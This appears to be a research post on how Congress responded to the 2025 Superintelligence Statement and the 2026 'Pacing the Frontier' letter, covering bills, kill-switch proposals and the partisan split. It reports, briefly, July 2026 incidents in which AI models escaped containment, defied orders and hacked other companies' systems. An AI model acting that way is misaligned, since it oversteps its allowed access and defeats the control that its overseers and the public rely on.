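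Twelve days later, on 11 May, Sen. Bernie Sanders urged Trump and Xi Jinping to make progress towards "a treaty to ban superintelligence" in a statement released by his office, *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*. He began the statement by recalling what the scientists at the Capitol had told him. This seems to be the first time he called for a ban, almost four months before he and Casar announced their bill.

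The best evidence that the Statement influenced Sanders is the order of events. His office had the text by March. In April he spent an evening with the man whose organization published it, and in May he adopted its central demand.

But Sanders could have reached the same idea in other ways. Hinton had been warning him in person since November. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told the April panel that countries urgently needed to stop, which he could have said without the Statement. Sanders also had a model for the treaty in nuclear arms control, and he brought up Reagan and Gorbachev at the panel and again on 11 May.

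His wording also points to the panel. In April he asked about superintelligence as "an artificial mind that exceeds human capabilities". In May he described it as "an artificial mind smarter than any human", operating beyond human control, and he used the same description when he announced the bill in September. None of these descriptions resembles the Statement's definition, and he never adopted its two conditions for lifting the prohibition.

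Tegmark and the other scientists probably influenced Sanders. The Statement may have helped, for instance by making it more respectable to ask for a prohibition, but its effect can't be separated from theirs. Tegmark did not credit the Statement. He told the panel that the previous five months had produced a "Bernie to Bannon coalition", which dates the shift to about a month after the Statement. Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026) reported that he illustrated the problem mainly with chatbots that harm young people.

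### The incidents of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had lost control of an AI model that then hacked into another company, and Anthropic and Meta soon reported similar incidents. Sanders had already asked two presidents for a ban in May, so the idea predates these incidents, but they explain why he turned his request into a bill with prison sentences.

On 10 August, Sanders (2026) wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta asking them to pause AI development, and warned that he and his Senate colleagues would act if they did not. He cited the incidents, the first viruses created with AI, a recent appeal by AI company employees and the companies' own promises to stop if their systems became too dangerous. He also quoted Bengio's remark that the incidents were a wake-up call, but not the call for a prohibition that Bengio had signed ten months earlier.

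The elections were another motive. Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026) described the letter as part of a progressive playbook that was shaping how candidates talked about AI, and predicted "messaging bills" rather than laws from this Congress. A permanent ban with 20-year sentences suits that purpose because it shows voters where a politician stands and would not have to be administered unless it passed.

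Sanders's own explanations need some caution. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of gambling with everyone's lives. Sanders responded that the people building AI admitted it could threaten humanity's future. "That is why I will soon be introducing legislation to ban superintelligence," he added, according to Common Dreams. But he had announced the legislation five days before Coxon resigned. Like most politicians, he justifies a policy with the latest news, whatever originally persuaded him, so he might not mention a year-old open letter even if it had influenced him. His silence about the Statement is therefore only modest evidence against its influence.

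At the end of the April panel, he gave his most personal account of why he took up the issue. He said he was not "a big tech guy" and had trouble running his own television, but he saw a crisis over the survival of the human race. He had expected to hear people in the Senate discuss it and heard nothing.

### Ocasio-Cortez and Casar

Neither Ocasio-Cortez nor Casar had a known position on superintelligence before the Statement, so there is nothing to measure a change against.

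Ocasio-Cortez's bill quotes the Statement, but the quotation came from the Senate version, and her own reasons were mostly about what AI is already doing. In the March announcement from Sen. Sanders's office, she blamed "all of this harm" on the lack of federal regulation. She then spoke of "existential harm", by which she might have meant either extinction or the surveillance, deepfakes and electric bills she had just listed.

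Casar's views are easier to follow because they changed quickly and publicly. On 10 August 2026, the same day as Sanders's letter, Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) asked Speaker Mike Johnson to immediately schedule hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies. Nineteen House Democrats signed, including the nonvoting delegate Eleanor Holmes Norton. They wanted the executives to testify under oath and independent experts to testify about the dangers.

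The letter gives two reasons, the July incidents and the threat to millions of jobs. Its signers suggest the incidents might be "the canary in the coal mine" for worse to come. The letter doesn't mention superintelligence or propose a ban, although four signers (Rashida Tlaib, Adelita Grijalva, Jesús "Chuy" García and Jim McGovern) had already cosponsored the House bill that quotes the Statement. Speaker Johnson was unmoved, and by mid-September he had signaled that there would be no action on AI before a six-week recess ending after Election Day, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

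Less than four weeks after asking for hearings, Casar was calling for a permanent ban. In the television clip that Grabien posted, he explained that every few days there was more news of companies admitting that their models had escaped control or defied orders. He wanted a nonproliferation agreement like those of the Cold War. Those incidents and his work with Sanders explain the change far better than the Statement, which was then ten months old.

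There is one small sign that FLI's arguments had reached Casar. Tegmark had told Sanders's panel in April that AI was less regulated than sandwiches, and when Casar and Sanders announced their bill, Casar said AI was "less regulated than the average food truck". He could easily have thought of the comparison himself, and even if he borrowed it, it doesn't come from the Statement.

Casar reacted just as fast in November. According to Reason, he posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement) a day after METR published its estimate of Anthropic's faster progress.

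### Hawley, Blumenthal, Murphy and Krishnamoorthi

Hawley and Blumenthal are the clearest cases of no change. In September 2026 they were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on the testing bill they had introduced before the Statement, and they had not replaced it with a prohibition. According to Solender, the two senators wrote that incidents of "rogue AI agent swarms" hacking into websites had "removed lingering doubts" about what AI agents could do. They also argued that tests run by the industry were not enough. They presumably cited the incidents to persuade colleagues to support the bill.

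Murphy's warning in November 2025 that AI would "destroy us" was a response to a cyberattack. His other known remark on advanced AI, that its economic and spiritual effects could make democracies collapse, has no firm date and is about a different danger from the one in the Statement. He may have become more worried that autumn, but nothing connects this to the Statement.

Krishnamoorthi said in June 2025 that nobody should release AI until it is known to be safe. That was already close to the Statement, and he is not known to have changed his position since.

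Khanna has been fairly consistent. In June 2025 he asked whether some high-risk systems should face mandatory outside checks. In September 2026, on the day Sanders and Casar released the text of their ban, he called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards", Roll Call reported. He had appeared with Sanders at Stanford and signed Casar's letter, so he was close to both sponsors, but in that statement he asked for inspections rather than a ban.

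### Lieu and Moran's kill switch

Lieu did change his position. In 2024 he wanted to know what threat or harm a law on frontier AI would prevent. On 23 July 2026 he and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, and the announcement from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), seems to answer that question. It describes the danger as "no longer theoretical" and cites two recent events, OpenAI's loss of control and the Commerce Department's use of an export law, for lack of a better legal tool, to shut down two Anthropic models with advanced hacking abilities.

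The bill has three main parts:

- Developers of the most powerful AI would have to keep the technical ability to slow down, suspend or fully shut down their systems.
- The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, could order a slowdown or shutdown of a system that can cause catastrophic harm. The response would depend on how serious the incident was.
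- Companies would have to report incidents and preserve the records that investigators need.

This is a substantial new power, but it rests on a different view of the problem from the Statement's. The bill would let companies build ever more capable AI as long as somebody can turn it off. Many supporters of the Statement fear that a superintelligent system would stop people from turning it off, in which case a legal duty to maintain an off switch would not help much.

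FLI supported the bill anyway. Its national security lead, Hamza Chaudhry, said the power to deactivate dangerous systems was necessary and that it would "guarantee American leadership in AI". Mark Beall, who had signed the Statement, compared the bill to brakes, which let cars go fast, and predicted that it would help American AI accelerate. Neither mentioned the Statement in the announcement. Only Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI brought up superintelligence, adding that more work was needed on the risk of human extinction.

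Lieu may have started drafting before July, since a bill like this usually takes longer than a few weeks. In that case, the incidents explain the bill's timing and how he promoted it, but perhaps not why he changed his mind. Even so, nothing suggests that the Statement changed it. Lieu had signed a warning about extinction in 2023, so he knew of the idea before FLI published the Statement.

Moran's position changed less. In the kill switch announcement, he said AI "is going to keep advancing, and it should", provided that humans keep the ability to control it. He had said something similar at the June 2025 hearing, so his bill addresses a concern he already had.

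Jay Obernolte, who led the House AI task force with Lieu, may also have changed his position. In 2024 he opposed federal licenses for frontier AI. By September 2026 he and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, were championing what Solender called a comprehensive AI regulation bill. But a bill can be comprehensive without requiring licenses, so the two positions may be compatible.

### Which other causes fit the dates?

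| Possible cause | When | What it explains well | What it doesn't explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton and other scientists | From November 2025 | Sanders's growing alarm and his call for a treaty | Why Casar and Lieu acted in summer 2026 |
| Anger over data centers | Organized demand by December 2025 | The data center moratorium | A ban on superintelligence |
| Company leaders' own warnings | Throughout, with new remarks in 2026 | The arguments in Sanders's bills | Why anyone changed position when they did |
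| The July 2026 incidents | July 2026 | Casar's letter, the pause letter and the timing of the ban bill | Sanders's call for a ban in May |
| Warnings from AI company staff | Summer and September 2026 | New urgency in September | The ban bill, which Sanders had already announced when Coxon resigned |

The Statement came out in October 2025, and no member of Congress took up its demand that autumn. That delay makes the third test hard to pass on timing alone, though it doesn't rule out a slow effect. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), published two days after Coxon's resignation, described the public backlash until then as mostly about lost jobs, deepfakes, power bills and data centers. If that is right, the Statement had not made superintelligence a leading political issue in its first ten months.

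### Why the January 2026 survey cannot show change

The January 2026 survey of every sitting member seems like it could settle the question. It found about 20 members who took AGI seriously and 151 without substantial quotes. Claude collected the quotes, and a second AI model, GPT-4o, then scored how seriously each member took AGI, how much they worried about extinction risk and how much they focused on competition with China.

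The survey found no obvious partisan split in awareness of AGI, but the members most worried about extinction were mostly Democrats.

The survey can't show whether the Statement changed anyone's mind, because it measures each member once rather than both before and after 22 October 2025. Its quotes come from both periods, and Dan Crenshaw, a Texas Republican, made the list partly because of a podcast he recorded in 2023. The author warned that politicians change their opinions constantly, so it is hard to know which are current.

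Repeating the survey today would not solve this. The author called the scores noisy, and a newer model could rate the same quotes differently, so a member's score might change even if their position had not. The 151 blanks do not show indifference either. If Claude found a quote for one of those members next time, the member might have started talking about AI, or the search might have worked better.

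For a fairer comparison, a researcher could collect dated quotes from both periods, remove the dates and any mention of the Statement, and have the same model score each quote several times. The scores could show which members had become more worried, but not whether the Statement, Hinton's warnings or the July incidents caused the change. A member's own explanation and the order of events therefore matter more here than a score.

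## How did Congress receive the July 2026 letter from AI company employees, by comparison?

On 28 July 2026, nine months after the Statement came out, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter. At least three members of Congress cited it within a month, and one of them introduced a bill that his office presented as a response to the letter. The Statement drew only one known response from Congress in its first month, a remark by Don Beyer, and no bill quoted it for five months.

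### What the employees asked for

The letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), starts from the companies' belief that they may be close to automating AI research, with AI systems doing much of the work of building better ones. The signatories saw a real risk that AI would then improve "beyond our ability to understand or control" it. They argued that society might need time to respond, but that no company or country wants to slow down while its rivals carry on.

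The employees asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. The letter doesn't specify the tools, though they would presumably include ways for one country to check that another had slowed down. The employees didn't ask anyone to slow down now. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described the tools as something to have ready in case a slowdown becomes necessary. The words "superintelligence" and "extinction" don't appear in the request or the two paragraphs before it.

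According to Willison (2026), the letter had 1,324 signatures by 2 August. The Statement had far more, but none of the heads of the leading AI companies had signed it. The letter's signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic; the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines; and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies.

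Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduced a count from the evening of the letter's release, which listed 546 signatories from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google. By a rough comparison with LinkedIn's staff numbers, that was about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's.

The letter's request was easier to accept than the Statement's, as Dean Ball's response shows. In October 2025, he had argued that a worked-out version of the Statement "would not feel nice to sign". By the time of the letter, he was head of strategic futures at OpenAI. He signed *Pacing the Frontier* and said he was proud to do so. He didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but thought it would be negligent not to have a plan for one.

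Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, called the letter "decent by the standards of 2024" but too mild. He objected that the letter's phrase "emerging risks" could mean either today's security problems or the replacement of humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was vague, but thought the vagueness was deliberate and worthwhile because it let people with very different fears sign the same text.

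### Three members who cited it

Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, was the first member of Congress known to have responded, on 4 August, seven days after the letter came out. In his office's statement, *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026), he named the letter, summarized its request accurately and endorsed it, a stronger response than Beyer's remark about the Statement. But he began the statement with the escapes of OpenAI and Anthropic models in July and called for mandatory rules, which were not part of the letter's request. The bill he introduced a month later, the Stop Rogue AI Act, was about voluntary guidelines for AI agents and would not set up an international effort.

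Bernie Sanders was next, on 10 August, when he wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta asking them to pause development. He quoted the employees' warning about losing control but didn't name *Pacing the Frontier* or mention that one of the recipients, Amodei, had signed it. He also told the three men that their own top scientists had called for "a pause button". That was a loose paraphrase, because the employees wanted the means to slow AI development later, if necessary, whereas Sanders wanted the companies to stop at once.

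The third was George Whitesides, a California Democrat. He introduced the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act on 27 August, 30 days after the letter, and it went to the House Science Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10180 (119th)*. His office wrote that the bill "responds directly to Pacing the Frontier" and pointed out that chief executives, co-founders and chief scientists had signed the letter (Office of Rep. Whitesides).

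Pat Harrigan, the North Carolina Republican who introduced the bill with him, explained the bill differently. His office's release, *Congressman Pat Harrigan Co-Leads Bipartisan Bill to Track Self-Improving AI* (2026), does not mention the letter and stresses that companies would take part voluntarily and face no new mandates. Harrigan shares the employees' worry that AI could speed up its own development, but he may have had no opinion about their request. He was still the only cosponsor in early September, according to PRIA's bill-tracking page, *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act*.

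Other members may have responded on social media or in interviews, so three is a minimum.

### September's alarm is harder to attribute

Congress became much more agitated about AI in September, but mostly because of warnings other than the letter. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, attributed this to Anthropic insiders who had warned that week that AI could end humanity.

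On 16 September, Beyer and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, led ten House members, seven Democrats and three Republicans, in urging House leaders to pass AI legislation quickly. They asked for votes on existing bipartisan bills, not for an international effort. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026) mentions the OpenAI cyberattacks and "subsequent warnings from leaders and researchers at prominent AI companies". Those warnings could include *Pacing the Frontier*, but the release does not name or quote it, and the September warnings were much more recent.

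The same month, Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz, and Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar were drafting a safety bill. Semafor reported that Cruz said the bill was about catastrophic biological or nuclear risks. Nothing public connects this bill to the employees' letter either.

Some state legislators did take up the idea of pacing. In *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down*, from the Office of State Sen. Andrew Gounardes, members of several state legislatures called on the companies to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that outsiders could verify. They addressed the companies directly because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act.

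### What the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would do

The bill gives new instructions to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that develops technical standards. NIST also tests AI models through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It can test a model before release if the developer signs a memorandum of understanding, a voluntary agreement that sets the terms.

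The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026) makes three changes:

- NIST would have to assess trends in what AI systems can do, including how well they can carry out AI research on their own.
- NIST could not agree to test a frontier model before release unless the developer promised to disclose, on request, how much it had used AI to build that model. This could include figures the company already keeps, an estimate of how much work the AI did without human review, and the method behind the estimate.
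- Each of these tests would have to examine whether the model can do AI research autonomously.

If a company built a new model largely with the help of its previous one, the bill would let NIST ask what share of the code the older model wrote and how much of that code no human had checked. Outsiders now learn such things mostly when a company decides to publish them.

The bill places obligations on NIST rather than on the companies, so a developer that dislikes the questions can decline to sign. NIST would then have to refuse to test the model, which could leave the government knowing less than before. The bill provides no money, sets no penalties and does not require NIST to publish what it learns.

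The bill also leaves out most of what the employees requested. It contains no international effort and no tool for slowing anything down. It would, however, provide information about how much automated research is going on, which any attempt to pace that research would need. Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI employee who signed the letter, made roughly this argument when he said that governments should start with more transparency at home, though he added that transparency alone would not solve an international race.

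The bill is therefore a modest first step towards the letter's request. It is still closer to that request than the data center bill, S. 4214, is to the Statement it quotes.

### The two letters side by side

| | The Statement | *Pacing the Frontier* |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 22 October 2025 | 28 July 2026 |
| Request | Prohibit superintelligence until two conditions are met | US support for an international effort to build tools for pacing AI |
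| First known direct response | Within a week, by Beyer (D) | 7 days, by Gottheimer (D) |
| Members who cited it in the first 30 days | 1 Democrat | 2 Democrats and 1 independent |
| Strongest response in the first 30 days | Remark | Endorsement, and a bill presented as a response |
| First bill linked to it | 154 days, S. 4214 | 30 days, H.R. 10180 |
| How the bill uses it | Quotes it in the findings | Doesn't mention it; the sponsor's press release does |
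| Does the bill carry out the request? | No | Only a first step |
| Known sponsors and cosponsors of linked bills | 10 Democrats and 1 independent | 1 Democrat and 1 Republican |

The first response from Congress came about equally fast for the letter and the Statement, but the later responses differed. After Beyer's comment, no other member is known to have cited the Statement until Sanders introduced the data center bill in March.

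More members of Congress have supported the Statement than the letter, counting the eleven who put their names to a bill that quotes the Statement, though many of them may have done so for other reasons. The Statement has also had nine more months to gain supporters.

The House's absence during the government shutdown probably reduced the response to the Statement. That can't explain the whole difference between the two responses, because the House is normally away for most of August too, and Gottheimer and Whitesides still responded to the letter that month.

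### Why did the second letter do better?

The signatories' jobs clearly mattered to the members who responded. Gottheimer cited warnings from "the people building" AI tools, Sanders used nearly the same phrase, and Whitesides's office listed the signatories' titles. A member who cites Anthropic's chief executive does not have to persuade skeptics that an outside scientist like Geoffrey Hinton understands the industry better than the companies do. Company staff also have more routine contact with Congress. Semafor reported that AI companies and advocacy groups were already commenting on the draft of the Klobuchar–Cruz–Thune bill.

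The narrower request probably also helped. Gottheimer could support the letter and say in the same statement that America must lead in AI, which would have been awkward if the letter had called for a prohibition. Sanders, by contrast, used the moderate letter to support an immediate pause. But a modest request was apparently not enough to produce legislation, since nobody is known to have introduced a bill for the international effort.

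The comparison cannot separate the two explanations, the mild request and the support of company leaders, because the request was mild partly so that those leaders would sign. Mowshowitz praised the letter for striking the best available balance between what it said and who would sign it. The 2023 extinction statement, which Ted Lieu signed, doesn't help separate them either, because it also had company leaders' support and its text was even milder.

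OpenAI disclosed the first of the July incidents on 21 July, a week before the letter, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Gottheimer, Sanders and Whitesides all cited the incidents alongside the letter, so it is unclear from their statements which mattered more. The incidents prompted some members to speak before the letter was published. When Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, which would require independent safety reviews of the most powerful AI systems, their Republican colleague Erin Houchin cited the escaped system (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan).

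The subject of Whitesides's bill is better evidence that the letter itself had some influence. The incident that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July was a failure to contain AI agents during a cybersecurity test. A member reacting only to that would more likely propose rules on containment or shutdown, as Lieu and Nathaniel Moran did with their kill switch bill. Whitesides chose to monitor how far AI is automating AI research, which the employees had written about. But Moran had already asked about automated AI research at the June 2025 hearing. Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, has also urged federal agencies to evaluate AI that can improve itself, again through voluntary testing. According to Leodex's *Senator Banks urges Trump administration to evaluate autonomous AI systems*, he did so in a letter backing a June 2026 executive order on AI cybersecurity, so the employees need not have prompted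 him.

The FRONTIER Act suggests that Congress was already paying more attention by the summer of 2026, regardless of the employees' actions, because nobody drafts a bill like that within two days of a disclosure. A 4 August letter from senators, which asked how the administration decides that an AI model threatens national security, suggests the same. The Office of Sen. Warner (2026) traced the dispute behind that letter to export controls the administration had fully lifted by 30 June. The employees' July 2026 letter therefore reached offices that already had bills under way and staff working on advanced AI.

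Two members responded in both periods, and comparing their earlier and later responses is slightly fairer than comparing different groups of members. Beyer was worried about advanced AI all along, so a change in circumstances must explain why he went from making a remark in October 2025 to leading a demand for legislation in September 2026. That change could have been the incidents, the warnings from insiders or the better chance of finding Republican partners.

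Sanders treated the two letters much alike. He quoted the Statement in March and *Pacing the Frontier* in August without naming either, and used each to support a demand its signatories had not made. He cited neither when he announced his ban on superintelligence in September. He seems to have regarded the second letter as one more piece of expert testimony.

There are only two letters, and they differ in signatories, requests and timing, so nobody can tell how much each difference affected Congress's response. Whitesides's office could help clarify whether the letter prompted its bill by saying when it began work on it. The posted text is dated 20 August, 23 days after the letter, which is quick but possible for a four-page bill. If drafting began before 28 July, the idea for the bill didn't come from the letter, though the letter gave Whitesides a good way to introduce it.

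## Did the left–right mix of signatories carry over into Congress?

The mix mostly did not carry over. The signatories ranged from Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck on the right to prominent Democrats such as Susan Rice. But the members of Congress who have cited the Statement or put their names to a bill that quotes it include at least eleven Democrats and Bernie Sanders, an independent who caucuses with them. None appears to be a Republican.

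No Republican in Congress appears to have backed a prohibition on superintelligence by early December 2026. Support in Congress has so far followed the traditional left–right spectrum, although Axios observed when Sanders announced his ban with Greg Casar that his position didn't fully fit it. On 4 November, the day after Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections, Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, called for a ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI. She wanted them at the top of her party's agenda "on day 1", according to Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, had backed a pause on advanced AI in September.

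A Republican could have endorsed a ban on superintelligence in a local interview that national reporters missed. But reporters spent September asking Republicans about the dangers of AI, and such an endorsement would have been more newsworthy than most of the stories they published.

### What worried Republicans have supported instead

Many Republicans take the danger seriously. On 14 September 2026, Trump posted that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was a hoax, as Solender reported. More than a dozen Republican members then told the news channel MS NOW that they took AI's risks seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). Senator Kevin Cramer of North Dakota called Trump's stance "the least popular position in America". Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana spoke of a "Terminator risk", in which AI systems become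 something like an independent species and "no longer work for us". Many of the Statement's signatories have a similar fear.

The bills that Republicans have put their names to are milder than a ban, and each of these has a Democratic partner:

| Republican | What the bill would do | Democratic partner |
|---|---|---|
| Josh Hawley (MO) | Make developers of the most powerful AI take part in federal testing | Richard Blumenthal (CT) |
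| Nathaniel Moran (TX) | Require an off switch for powerful AI | Ted Lieu (CA) |
| Jay Obernolte (CA) | Make large developers publish safety frameworks, and override state laws on AI development for three years | Lori Trahan (MA) |
| Pat Harrigan (NC) | Monitor AI's ability to improve itself, with voluntary participation | George Whitesides (CA) |
| Mike Lawler (NY) | Publish voluntary guidelines for AI agents | Josh Gottheimer (NJ) |

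None of these bills would forbid a company to build superintelligence. Kennedy also had a kill switch bill, but opponents blocked it in the Senate in mid-September, according to *Senate Bill to Stop an AI 'Terminator' Throttled* (Lower, 2026) on the conservative site RedState. Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who also rejected the word "hoax", told Roll Call he wanted the industry to start "a kind of Manhattan Project" to work out how to regulate itself, after which Congress could turn some of the results into law. Roll Call's article, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), also reported that Senate Republicans had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch that day.

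Hawley has since gone further, though on data centers rather than superintelligence. In February, he and Blumenthal proposed only that data centers supply their own power, so that households would not pay for it. In the week after the midterms, he urged Senate Republicans to act before they lost their majority, and one of his proposals was a national moratorium on data centers. This is roughly the policy that Sanders has advocated since December 2025. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) described Hawley's move as a reaction to Republican losses in swing states and deep red ones, and voters' anger explains it better than the Statement does.

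### The Declaration and the Assembly

The alliance between left and right continued outside Congress. In March 2026, FLI and its partners published *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*. Its 33 principles include keeping humans in charge of AI and protecting people's liberty, according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026).

More than 40 organizations have endorsed the Declaration. They include the Institute for Family Studies and the Congress of Christian Leaders on the right, and the American Federation of Teachers and Progressive Democrats of America on the left. The politically recognizable organizations lean left overall, with several unions and progressive campaign groups but only a few conservative groups.

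On 15 September, FLI hosted the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington, an all-day event meant to make Congress move faster on AI. Several hundred people attended, according to *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026). Sanders spoke, followed by Bannon.

Sanders and two Democrats, Casar and Trahan, were the members of Congress who took part. Trahan told the audience that her bill with Obernolte should "just be the start". The day before, Axios listed one Republican member among the speakers, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who had led the Senate's 99–1 vote against the state-law moratorium. News coverage of the event does not confirm that she spoke. If she agreed to appear, that would still suggest interest, but if she did not speak, the best-known speaker from the right was Bannon, who holds no office.

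Sanders and Bannon also wanted different things. Sanders asked Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping that would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Curi (2026) reported in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* that Bannon wanted to "quarantine" American AI technology from the Chinese Communist Party before turning to regulation at home. Doing both would be hard, because a government is unlikely to sign a treaty with a country that is trying to cut off its access to AI technology.

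Stan reported that Bannon did not expect Congress to act quickly enough and wanted "executive action" from the White House instead. Earlier, in June 2025, he had thousands of listeners contact their senators. This change may partly explain why his signature brought no Republican votes for a prohibition, since he doesn't seem to have asked Republican members for any.

### The NOTUS survey

The best measure of the party split is a survey that Anusha Mathur published in mid-2026 on the Washington news site NOTUS. Mathur collected members' public statements and bills on AI and found enough to classify 256 of the 535 senators and representatives as generally critical of AI, generally positive, or mixed. Mathur then emailed every member to ask whether they agreed. Ten gave interviews and 38 others sent statements, and Mathur reclassified some of them.

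Nearly 70% of the Republicans came out as positive and under 15% as critical. Among Democrats, nearly 60% were critical and under 15% positive. With 118 Republicans in the survey, that makes at most 17 Republican critics. (The party totals add up to 255 rather than 256, which is too small an error to matter.)

Mathur acknowledged that the sorting was subjective. It also leaves out more than half of Congress, and the members who had said enough about AI to be included may hold stronger views than the rest. For the Statement, the bigger problem is that a member could count as "critical" for defending state AI laws or worrying about privacy, without ever having thought about superintelligence. A Republican who feared extinction but wanted more data centers could have counted as positive or mixed.

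The survey is therefore better evidence about regulation in general than about a prohibition. Still, the LessWrong survey of January 2026, which used a different method, also found that the members most worried about extinction were mostly Democrats.

Mathur's exchange with congressional offices gives a rare view of how staff handle the subject. The first version of the database listed a dozen more Democrats as critical. After the emails went out, anxious communications staff called, wrote and texted to argue that "critical" was too simple and that their member had a nuanced view that considered both innovation and public safety.

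Representative Dave Min of California was one of the Democrats Mathur moved. At a roundtable earlier in the year, Min had said he feared "a revolution on our hands" if Congress didn't prepare for AI. Mathur put him in the mixed group because his new statement mentioned AI's "tremendous innovation" before its risks.

The dozen members are about 9% of the Democrats surveyed. Without their complaints, close to 70% of the Democrats would have counted as critical, making the two parties near mirror images. Only one Republican office asked Mathur for a change, from mixed to very positive. A Democratic office that objects to the word "critical" would be hard to persuade to support a ban that carries prison sentences.

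### Why did the parties split?

Part of the answer is that most Republicans want less regulation of business in general. Representative Tom McClintock of California told Mathur that "the less government is involved in this, the better". A member who thinks this can oppose a ban without having any particular view about AI. But general opposition to regulation can't be the whole explanation, because Hawley and Moran were willing to support compulsory testing and government shutdown orders.

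For Republicans like Moran, competition with China is probably a larger obstacle. Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters on 15 September that AI companies could slow down voluntarily, but "we cannot have a moratorium on the development of AI" because the United States would lose its edge to China. Some Democrats share this worry, including Ritchie Torres, who wanted the United States to reach superintelligence first. Competition with China therefore helps explain why so few members of either party want a ban, but not why those few are all on the Democratic side.

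Trump's opposition explains more of that difference. In 2024, the House's AI task force had twelve members from each party, and Don Beyer recalled that all 24 supported its 85 recommendations. Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, told Mathur that Trump's hands-off approach at the start of his term "really set things back in Congress". Magaziner is not a neutral source, but the timing fits his account, since the task force reached its agreement before Trump returned to office.

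Trump became more openly hostile to limits on AI in September 2026. At the United Nations on 22 September, he rejected a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", Roll Call reported. He also said he would call AI "superintelligence" because "artificial" made it sound fake. *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (Stan, 2026) reported that he promised to encourage the technology rather than rein it in.

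A week later, Trump signed an executive order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) called the start of a new era. The order binds only federal agencies, but in October Trump called anyone who still said "artificial intelligence" the enemy (Stanciuc, 2026, *President Donald Trump says anyone using the term 'artificial intelligence'*). On 6 November, Previty reported that Trump had also promised to work with states that wanted to expand the technology (2026, *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'*).

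Trump uses "superintelligence" to mean AI in general, so these remarks show that he opposes most limits on AI, which would include the Statement's, but not that he wants AI that outperforms all humans at nearly everything. His new usage also creates a problem for any Republican who agrees with the Statement, because a call to prohibit superintelligence sounds like a call to prohibit all AI to people who have adopted his wording.

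The MS NOW interviews suggest that fear of Trump did not stop Republicans from admitting the danger. But a member risks less by disagreeing with him in an interview than by cosponsoring a ban that he would almost certainly veto. Raw Story's *MAGA senator creating a mess for Trump over president's newest obsession* (2026), relaying a Politico report, described even Hawley's milder campaign as exposing a split in the party. Johnson, who decides what the House votes on, also supports Trump. He defended Trump's "hoax" remark, saying that Trump was only dismissing predictions that everyone would be dead within ten years, Raw Story reported in September.

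Campaign money is a weaker explanation for the party split. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Mathur that AI companies were putting "a tremendous amount of money" into the 2026 elections. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections, and at the Assembly, Sanders challenged the companies' chief executives to stop funding those that oppose candidates who want serious limits on AI. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, lost a congressional primary that centered on AI safety. Mathur plausibly suggested that the money is one reason Democrats hesitate to become the anti-AI party. But it would explain the gap between the parties only if it influenced Republicans more than Democrats, and there is no good evidence of that.

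Sanders may put Republicans off. He is a democratic socialist, his partner on the bill leads the Congressional Progressive Caucus, and the bill would create a new cabinet department. Wu (2026), in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*, reported that the bill's supporters also saw it as a priority for potential Democratic presidential candidates. Few Republicans would want to help those candidates.

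But no Republican appears to have proposed a prohibition in the more than ten months between the Statement and Sanders's announcement. Hawley's call for a data center moratorium also suggests that a Republican can adopt a policy associated with Sanders if enough voters want it. So Sanders's association with the ban probably reduced Republican support for it, but less than Trump's opposition and the fear of falling behind China did.

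### The case against a ban, and the replies

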